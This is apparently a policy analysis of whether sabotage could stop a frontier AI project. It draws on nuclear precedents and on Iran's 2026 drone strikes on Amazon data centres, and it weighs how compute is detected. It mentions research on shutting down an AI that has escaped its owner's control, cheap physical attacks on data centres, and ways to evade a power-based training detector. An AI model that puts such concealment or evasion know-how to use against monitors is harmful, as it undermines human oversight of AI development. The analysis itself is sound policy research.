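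Both programmes had one main facility, and neither was close to producing a weapon. Both also depended on foreign suppliers, which made rebuilding difficult. A leading AI developer differs on most of these points. It has several data centres and its own experts, though it depends on outside suppliers for chips.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet computer worm is the main precedent for covert sabotage, the second rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has formally acknowledged responsibility. The worm made some centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while control room operators saw normal readings. Iranian engineers therefore had reason to suspect faulty equipment until outside security researchers exposed the worm in 2010.

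Around the end of 2009, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Stuxnet probably caused much of this loss, though the machines also often broke down for other reasons. Officials in the Obama administration privately estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during 2010. By 2013 Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

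Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and these attacks may partly have been revenge. Stuxnet supports the claim that a state can sabotage a rival's programme without starting a war. It is weaker evidence that sabotage deters, since Iran kept enriching uranium after learning of the sabotage.

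### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild. In 2024, Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes for the first time. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in a 12-day campaign, and the United States joined with bunker-busting bombs.

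President Trump said that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that estimates could differ so much because satellites clearly show damage above ground, while damage below ground must largely be inferred.

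Later estimates are more useful. Slattery, Landay and Banco report that before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year. Two countries with almost complete control of the air had added about six months to the time Iran would need. That time would count only from when Iran decided to build a weapon, so the strikes did not necessarily delay a bomb by that much. An attack on an AI project that is already running would delay it immediately.

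On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much larger war. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* reports that two months into the war, American agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Most of the new strikes had hit conventional military targets, though Israel had also struck significant nuclear facilities. The unchanged estimate suggests that Iran had made little progress since the previous summer, but also that further bombing had added little delay.

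By late 2026 the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that were operating before June 2025, but Iran probably still had most of its enriched uranium. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate of about 440 kilograms at 60% purity, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

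Foreign governments also know less about the programme than they did before the attacks. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, and its foreign ministry sees no prospect of improvement while the present situation lasts, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). This is a bad precedent for MAIM, which relies on inspectors to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, because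 a country that has been attacked once may never let inspectors back in.

Iran retaliated both times. In 2025 it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting soon stopped. The second war has lasted much longer. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end it, but in early December they were still exchanging strikes, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran has also struck data centres in the Gulf.

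It is less clear whether Iran is now trying harder to get a bomb. Its nuclear energy chief said after the first strikes that production would continue without interruption, and by January 2026 a new roof covered one of the ruined buildings at Natanz. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a site Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. American analysts doubted in July that military pressure would soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a weapon, and its leaders may fear that trying would bring more bombing.

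The Iranian case offers MAIM's supporters some encouragement. Two governments went to war over a weapon that did not yet exist, and Iran still has no known bomb. But they achieved this by returning to bomb a much weaker country that could not threaten their survival.

### Attacks that governments planned but did not make

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to keep its monopoly. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950, and Eisenhower's government also rejected it. In the early years, planners had few bombs and little idea where the Soviet facilities were. They also expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning Western Europe.

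President Kennedy considered an attack on China's programme more seriously. His officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In 1963 they also sounded out Moscow about working together. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A State Department study that year had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the dangers of a strike. Fearon makes much the same argument about AGI.

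Fuhrmann describes several other plans:

| Planned attack | What happened |
|---|---|
| Egypt on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1967 | Israel struck first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
| Soviet Union on a South African plant, 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| India on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant, 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute |
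| Pakistan on Indian nuclear sites, 1984 | Neither country attacked, and in 1988 they agreed to spare each other's nuclear facilities |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | North Korea agreed to limit its programme in return for aid, though the deal later collapsed |

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the would-be attacker. The nuclear cases include examples of all three. Iran dispersed and buried its facilities, which reduced the damage but did not prevent an attack. Fear of retaliation helped protect North Korea until it reached a deal that reassured Washington for a time. Reassurance can fail, as when Israel attacked Osirak despite the inspections. Mueller also points out that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert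 attacks, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

### Whether anyone has struck a nuclear-armed rival's programme

No nuclear-armed state is known to have bombed another's nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, while the two countries were fighting along their border. China had first tested a bomb five years earlier. A Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to a strike. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously and agreed to border talks that autumn. The threat thus seems to have influenced China, but it did not make China give up its nuclear weapons.

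Iraq attacked a nuclear-armed country's programme in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War. The missiles landed far from the reactor, and Israel did not retaliate. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and had little to lose. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not answer with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was also already at war, and it hit aircraft rather than the factories and laboratories that make the weapons.

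Covert sabotage has a peacetime precedent. According to press reports from 2015, the United States tried to use a worm like Stuxnet against North Korea around 2010, a few years after North Korea's first nuclear test. The attempt failed because the Americans couldn't get the worm into the isolated computers that ran the programme. This history makes the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder believable between nuclear powers, but it includes no peacetime missile strike between them.

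### What would push a state towards preventive war over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. The two RAND researchers identify variables that shape the pressure for such a war and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, though this doesn't rule out covert sabotage. They also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop another state from gaining one.

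As in Fearon's model, the pressure to attack is greatest when the shift in power would be large and sudden and the attacker would lose little in a war. A government also needs some confidence that an attack would prevent the shift, and that waiting, catching up or negotiating would be worse. Nuclear weapons fitted some of these conditions well and others poorly. For example, American officials expected China to get a bomb soon but thought it would change the balance of power only modestly.

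AGI could score very high if followers could never match the advantages it brought, and low if those advantages came slowly or followers could soon copy them. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, so a decision to attack would depend heavily on what leaders believed.

The finding about monopolies fits the nuclear record, in which the peacetime attackers mostly had nuclear weapons and their targets did not. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. If this is right, MAIM's supporters may be focusing on the wrong attacker. The United States might build AGI without a Chinese attack and then sabotage China's project to stay ahead. Sabotage would then help turn an AI lead into dominance instead of preventing it.

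Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether people who advise governments should tell policymakers how powerful AI could become, since leaders who believe it may be more willing to attack. But leaders who are kept ignorant might learn the truth suddenly and have little time to think. Sarah Kreps, who worked with Fuhrmann on the nuclear studies, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, because speed encourages developers to neglect safety.

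### How an AI project differs from a nuclear programme

Nuclear programmes and AI projects both rely on large facilities that take years to build, and outsiders struggle to tell peaceful work from military work in both. AI chips resemble centrifuges in that an attacker can destroy them and replacing them takes time. A model's weights are a little like enriched uranium, since they are the valuable product and people can move them quietly. But a developer can keep spare copies of its weights, whereas Iran has a fixed amount of uranium, which an attacker could in principle bury or seize. Bombing should therefore remove less of an AI developer's existing capability than it did of Iran's, though it could still slow the training of the next model.

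Civilian use would make an AI project a more sensitive target, but civilian use has not protected nuclear sites. Osirak was officially a research reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the Iranian power plant at Bushehr while it was under construction. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear plants. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that nuclear technology is a narrow field with visible infrastructure, whereas the military and civilian uses of AI are often identical. A strike on a major data centre could cut off hospitals, banks and foreign customers, some of them in the attacker's own country.

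Governments ran the nuclear programmes in these cases and could order them to stop. A private American company might begin an intelligence recursion before the president had decided whether to allow it, and a rival could mistake the company's plan for a national bid for dominance. But a level of sabotage that a government would tolerate may deter investors and insurers, and the company could then abandon a project that a government would have continued.

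AI also develops much faster than nuclear weapons programmes did. Kennedy and his successor had several years to think about China's bomb, and India considered attacking Kahuta for about five years. If a recursion takes months, a government will have much less time to study its options, consult allies or try diplomacy. A six-month delay made little difference to Iraq's programme, which ran for over a decade, but could decide an AI race.

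The stakes might also be higher with superintelligence. A state that failed to stop a rival's nuclear bomb could still build its own, as the Soviet Union and China did, and the nuclear powers could then deter each other. If the first state to build superintelligence could stop all others from building it, its rivals would not have that second chance. Governments that believed this would have a stronger reason to attack than any government had in the nuclear cases, so the restraint shown in those cases would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

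## Whether an attack could stop an AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one. If they are right, a rival could probably interrupt a project but would be less likely to end it, because the owner could repair the damage, move the work or start again. How quickly the project recovers depends mostly on how much computing power the owner has left.

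### How much computing one site holds

The largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be more than twice as large as any of these three sites when it is complete in 2028.

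These sites are expensive but quick to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, New Carlisle would cost about $46 billion. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Even the largest site has only a few per cent of American AI computing. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts 99 sites totalling 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and New Carlisle makes up about 6% of that. In September Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it was then tracking held 44% of the world's AI computing. These figures suggest that New Carlisle has roughly 3% of the world's total and 4% of America's. Power is only a rough guide to computing, because some chips do more per watt than others. Colossus 2, for example,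 ranks second by power but first by computing.

A saboteur would care more about the site's share of one developer's computing than about its share of the country's, and the first could be ten times the second. Suppose a developer has three months of work left. Losing a site with 10% of its computing would delay the work by ten days, losing one with 40% would delay it by two months, and losing one with 70% would delay it by seven months.

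The developer could shorten these delays by renting chips or by diverting its own from serving customers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a government that wanted to rescue a project would need to persuade or order only a few companies to make room. But capacity has become scarce, according to the head of an Amazon partner firm quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), so these companies would have to turn away other customers. A government might readily accept that in an emergency.

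China has less computing power to fall back on if a site is attacked. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a $6.4 billion site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 7% of what Colossus 2 has.

### What an attack leaves intact

A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes if each weight needs two bytes, and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger because it includes the information needed to resume training, but it is still easy to copy to another site. Destroying a data centre would therefore destroy the model only if its owner had kept no copy elsewhere.

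Owners have a reason to keep few copies of a model's weights, since each copy could be stolen. But a laboratory that locked its weights in one building to keep spies out would make them easier to destroy. It can reduce the conflict between preventing theft and surviving an attack by encrypting the spare copies and storing the keys elsewhere.

Developers can go back to a saved state, so the work they lose depends on how soon they notice the attack. After a power failure, they might lose an hour of work plus the time the machines are down. If tampering goes unnoticed for a week, they lose that week and however long it takes to find a version they trust. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice crude tampering early. Subtle tampering could go unnoticed until the end of training, in which case they would lose the whole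 run.

Even then, the second attempt should go faster than the first. Developers use much of the computing behind a new model for experiments that teach them which designs work, and they keep those lessons. They might also discover that sabotage, rather than a bad idea, caused a disappointing result.

The previous model also survives, and its owner can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), observes that the sites that can run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that can produce it. A developer that lost its largest data centre could still use its best existing AI to do research, write software or defend its networks. An intelligence recursion would slow down, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing, but it would not necessarily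 stop.

### Training at several sites at once

A developer can reduce the damage from a strike by spreading its work over many sites. This is difficult for a large training run because its chips have to stay synchronized. Each group of chips processes its own share of the data, then all the groups exchange corrections to keep every copy of the model the same. For a model with a trillion weights, the corrections come to about two terabytes. A link that carries ten terabits a second would need 1.6 seconds to send them one way, which is tolerable if each training step takes half a minute. Developers can also compress the corrections or exchange them less often, though the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation.

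Companies already train models across multiple buildings and campuses to get around local shortages of power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls this a growing focus of the industry. Google's largest clusters, around Omaha and Columbus, each include several campuses. In China, a test network that opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre, but Introl is a vendor, and the claim doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model across the network.

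An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse than a single training run, because thousands of AI researchers could work on separate experiments in separate places and exchange only their results. But the developers would still occasionally need a large, tightly connected cluster to train the next model.

Dispersing a project across many sites protects it well against missiles. A developer with ten equal sites loses a tenth of its speed if one is destroyed, and an attacker has to hit five to halve it. Dispersal protects much less against hackers and disloyal employees, because the same software and many of the same staff usually control all the sites. It also gives the owner more buildings, cables and contractors to secure. A dispersed project may therefore be easier to infiltrate even though it is harder to destroy, which would push a rival towards covert methods.

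### Lost chips and lost factories

A developer can restart a training run within hours, but has to wait for new chips. Suppose the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new AI computing that Bogaart and colleagues found continues, total capacity grows at the same rate, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of a country's chips. If the country keeps receiving its usual share of new ones, its capacity returns to the earlier level after

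ln(1 + *f*) / ln(2.5) years

Losing 4% of the chips would set the country back about 16 days. Losing half would set it back about five months, and losing all of them about nine months. The country would still be behind where it would have been without the attack, but the gap would shrink as new chips arrived.

The formula assumes that there are data centres to house the new chips. That would be true after the loss of one site, because more than 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity is under construction around the world (Arnold, 2026, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*). After the loss of most large sites, buildings and electrical equipment would probably be scarcer than chips, and recovery could take as long as building a new site, about two years.

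Destroying chip factories would have a slower but more lasting effect. Chips already in use would keep running, so the attack could not interrupt a recursion already under way. But advanced factories take years to build and equip, and after two years without new chips, the world would have about a sixth of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. The attack would also hurt every country that depends on those factories. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, so the attack would probably be part of a major war.

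The United States could slow China's recovery from an attack through export controls, which make it hard for China to buy the special fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. A Chinese developer that lost a large stock of chips would therefore wait much longer for new ones than an American developer would. However, China has the advantage of making many of the other parts that data centres need.

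### The case against going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to bury a large data centre. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual and total spending to reach several hundred billion dollars. They also say that cooling would be difficult, a tenfold expansion would be nearly impossible, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They don't provide a costed design, so the best check is to compare their figures with estimates for ordinary data centres.

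The argument that burying a data centre would take too long is strong. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. If burying it made construction take three to five times as long, a two-year project would take six to ten years, and the site would open at least four years later than an ordinary one. The power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace lasted for two of those four years, the largest ordinary site would have about five times the capacity of the buried one by the time the buried one opened.

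The cost estimate looks too high for a single gigawatt. The computing hardware would still cost about $30 billion underground. If burying the site raised the other costs fivefold, from $14 billion to $70 billion, the total would be $100 billion, a little over twice the usual price. Those other costs would have to rise almost twentyfold for the total to reach $300 billion. Several hundred billion dollars is believable for a site of three to five gigawatts, but an ordinary five-gigawatt site would cost about $220 billion. Amazon alone planned to spend that much on capital investment in 2026, and Arnold puts the figure for the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at nearly $750 billion. A rich country could therefore afford to bury a gigawatt or two of data centres if it started early enough.

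Burial would also leave part of the site exposed. A gigawatt of electricity turns into a gigawatt of heat, which the owner has to get rid of at the surface. The power lines and entrances would be vulnerable too. A strike could still shut the site down, but the chips would probably survive, and replacing pumps and transformers is cheaper than replacing $30 billion of hardware. Burial could therefore be worthwhile for a government that expected to lose a site for months and wanted to avoid losing it for good.

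### Cheap sabotage and power cuts

An attacker may be able to close a data centre for months without using missiles. Perrigo's Time article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a year-long assessment of data-centre security that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, completed in 2025. Gladstone's researchers visited a large site with former special forces personnel as part of the assessment. According to the firm, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

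The repair would take so long because many critical components come mostly or only from China, and some have backlogs of several years. Gladstone expects that China would withhold replacements if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Even a small attack could therefore cause a long delay, and China could prolong it without doing anything that resembled an attack.

The claim is hard to verify because Gladstone redacted the method. Its researchers learned of a real attempt on one component, which would have shut a site for months if it had worked. The attempt failed, so it is evidence that someone is trying, but not that the method is reliable. By the typical costs above, New Carlisle is more than twenty times as expensive as Gladstone's example. A site that size probably has many separate power and cooling units, so losing one component might close only part of it. Owners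 can also stockpile the scarcest parts, which is much cheaper than going underground.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity from outside may not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. They were studying whether American authorities could legally and quickly shut down an AI that had escaped its owner's control, and they consider disconnection from the grid a weak last resort.

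A foreign saboteur would not need a court order and could also try to disable the backup supply. Two events are too few to show how often backup power works. Still, they count against the idea that a rival could stop a project simply by disabling a nearby power plant. The rival would have to keep the power off until the site ran out of fuel and could get no more.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

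On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. These were possibly the first wartime attacks on data centres, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from the fire-fighting did more damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which are no use against drones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

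Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, and the remaining zone could not make up for the loss. Several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions. The strikes had little effect outside the region.

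Amazon told its customers to move to other regions and warned that recovery would be slow (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. In July, after a ceasefire had broken down, the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026).

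On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still trying to restore the other two Emirati zones, and most customers affected in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The Bahrain region was still out of service more than six months after the first strike, although later attacks may have added to the damage. Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

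The strikes drew no obvious reprisal specifically for them. The United States was already bombing Iran, and when it resumed bombing in July, its military command cited Iran's attacks on shipping. Amazon kept investing heavily elsewhere, including $6 billion for a third campus in Louisiana. The Emirates began to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

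These attacks confirm that cheap weapons can close a data centre for a long time, and that backup sites in the same area may fail together. But the attacks are weak evidence about whether an attack could stop a frontier AI project in a country with nuclear weapons. Iran was already at war with the United States and had little to lose by hitting an American company. Its targets were nearby, in small countries without nuclear weapons. China would have to fire missiles across an ocean at a nuclear power, or smuggle weapons into the United States, to hit a site in Indiana.

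The length of the outage is also a poor guide to how long an attack would stop an AI project. Amazon had little reason to hurry back into a war zone when most customers could use its data centers elsewhere. A government that considered a project vital to its survival would rebuild faster, or move the chips that still worked. But Amazon's customers needed only a small share of its worldwide capacity, and a developer that lost a gigawatt would find it harder to replace.

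### How AI hackers change the odds

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, an attacker with access to such a model can repeatedly target every supplier and contractor that a laboratory depends on.

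Defenders can use the same models, and have some advantages. They can examine their own software from the inside, while an outsider has less information. They can also watch for intruders, which nobody did in the institute's test. Above all, the developer of the leading model has it before anyone else does. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag in cyber skills, so the American side would probably have better tools whether it was defending its own laboratory or attacking a Chinese one. AI hacking thus tends to help the leader protect its own project and disrupt others.

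That advantage helps little if nobody acts on what the AI finds. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that a serious weakness went unrepaired for months after staff reported it on an internal channel. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated. Power and cooling equipment is even harder to fix, because owners rarely replace it and often depend on the manufacturer for updates. For the next few years, attackers may therefore find this equipment easier to disrupt than the AI software. Better models also don't stop a trusted employee from helping a foreign government, although they may help catch one who does.

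Breaking into a laboratory's network may cause only a short delay, because the laboratory can usually restore its software from a clean copy within days or weeks. To cause a longer delay, the intruder has to remain unnoticed or break something physical, as Stuxnet did in Iran. Better hacking should therefore increase the number of interruptions more than the length of each one, though frequent short interruptions could still slow a project a great deal.

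### How long each kind of attack might delay a project

The ranges below are rough judgements based on the estimates above. They assume a single successful attack on a leading American developer that keeps copies of its models in several places.

| Attack | Likely delay to the project | What decides the length |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a training run that the developers soon notice | A few days to a month | How long it takes to find a version they trust |
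| Tampering that they miss until the end | One to four months | The length of the run |
| Cutting a site's grid power | None to a few weeks | Backup power and fuel |
| Disabling or destroying one large site | Ten days to seven months | The site's share of the developer's computing |
| Destroying most of the country's large sites | Nine months to two years | New buildings and electrical equipment |
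| Disabling the leading chip factories | Little at first, then one to several years of lost growth | Rebuilding the factories |

The delays in the rows that involve lost chips would probably be longer for a Chinese developer. A country that had stored spare parts and spread its work over many sites would face delays near the bottom of each range.

The claim that sabotage is easy therefore holds for delays of weeks and perhaps a few months. Such delays could erase a three-month lead, but probably not an eight-month one unless the attacker struck repeatedly. To set a well-prepared American project back by a year or more, a rival would probably have to destroy many sites or the chip supply, and either would be an act of war.

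A short delay could set the leader back further if it came after recursive self-improvement had sped up the leader's progress. If progress were already ten times faster, the leader would lose as much in a one-month stoppage as it would once have lost in ten months. It could use its AI systems for the repairs, but the repairs would still have to wait for electrical transformers and chips.

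## Whether a rival could see the danger in time

A rival that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to find it, learn what its owner is doing, and attack before it is too late. A large data centre is fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to learn what goes on inside, and the danger would come from the work done there.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to disguise because they give off so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts recognise them in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. When the analysts read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. For one Google building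 in Omaha, the estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Satellite images can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. The report finds that satellites are well suited to tracking construction but much less useful for finding unknown sites or tracking activity in a finished building. They also can't show the chips inside.

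Documents fill some of the gaps. American developers usually need permits for their backup generators, and many local governments post these online, where foreign analysts can read them. Chinese sites are harder to study this way. Chip sales also leave records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) expect that even classified government programmes get their chips through channels that investigators could trace. Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it.

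On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Great powers can presumably find more, because they have better satellites, spies and intercepted messages. But Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, because cloud providers keep many of their rental deals secret, so a saboteur that had located every large data center might still not know which one to attack.

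### How large a hidden site could be

AI computing sites become harder to detect as they shrink, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large array of cooling towers, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual enough to notice, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

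Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. They can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100s would be about 9% of Colossus 2. A hidden site of this size would hold a small part of an American company's computing power, but for a Chinese developer it would be a major facility, larger than the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Concealment could therefore matter more if China made a secret bid, although such a project would have much less computing power than its American competitors.

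A data centre's electricity use is one of the harder things to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. They note that some naval reactors produce that much, so a government might power a secret site without using the public grid. They also report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts three years later. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect the usual ways of detecting data centres to work poorly when the sites are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded.

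Tracing chips from the factory might work better than looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be matched to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, more optimistically estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But under its plan, the United States and China work together and have access to manufacturers' customer records. A government acting alone against an uncooperative rival would probably find fewer.

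Large sites may also matter less in future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many places will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, even for work beyond today's frontier, though they don't say when.

### What a building doesn't reveal

Measuring a site's power use can reveal more than satellite images. During a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation. At that rate, constant monitoring would still produce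 about three false alarms a day per site, so it helps to combine observations.

They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. At its strongest, this method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the method also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

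The results are encouraging for inspectors but less useful to a rival acting alone, which would have to get a meter onto the site's power supply. The data are also simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can fool the detector.

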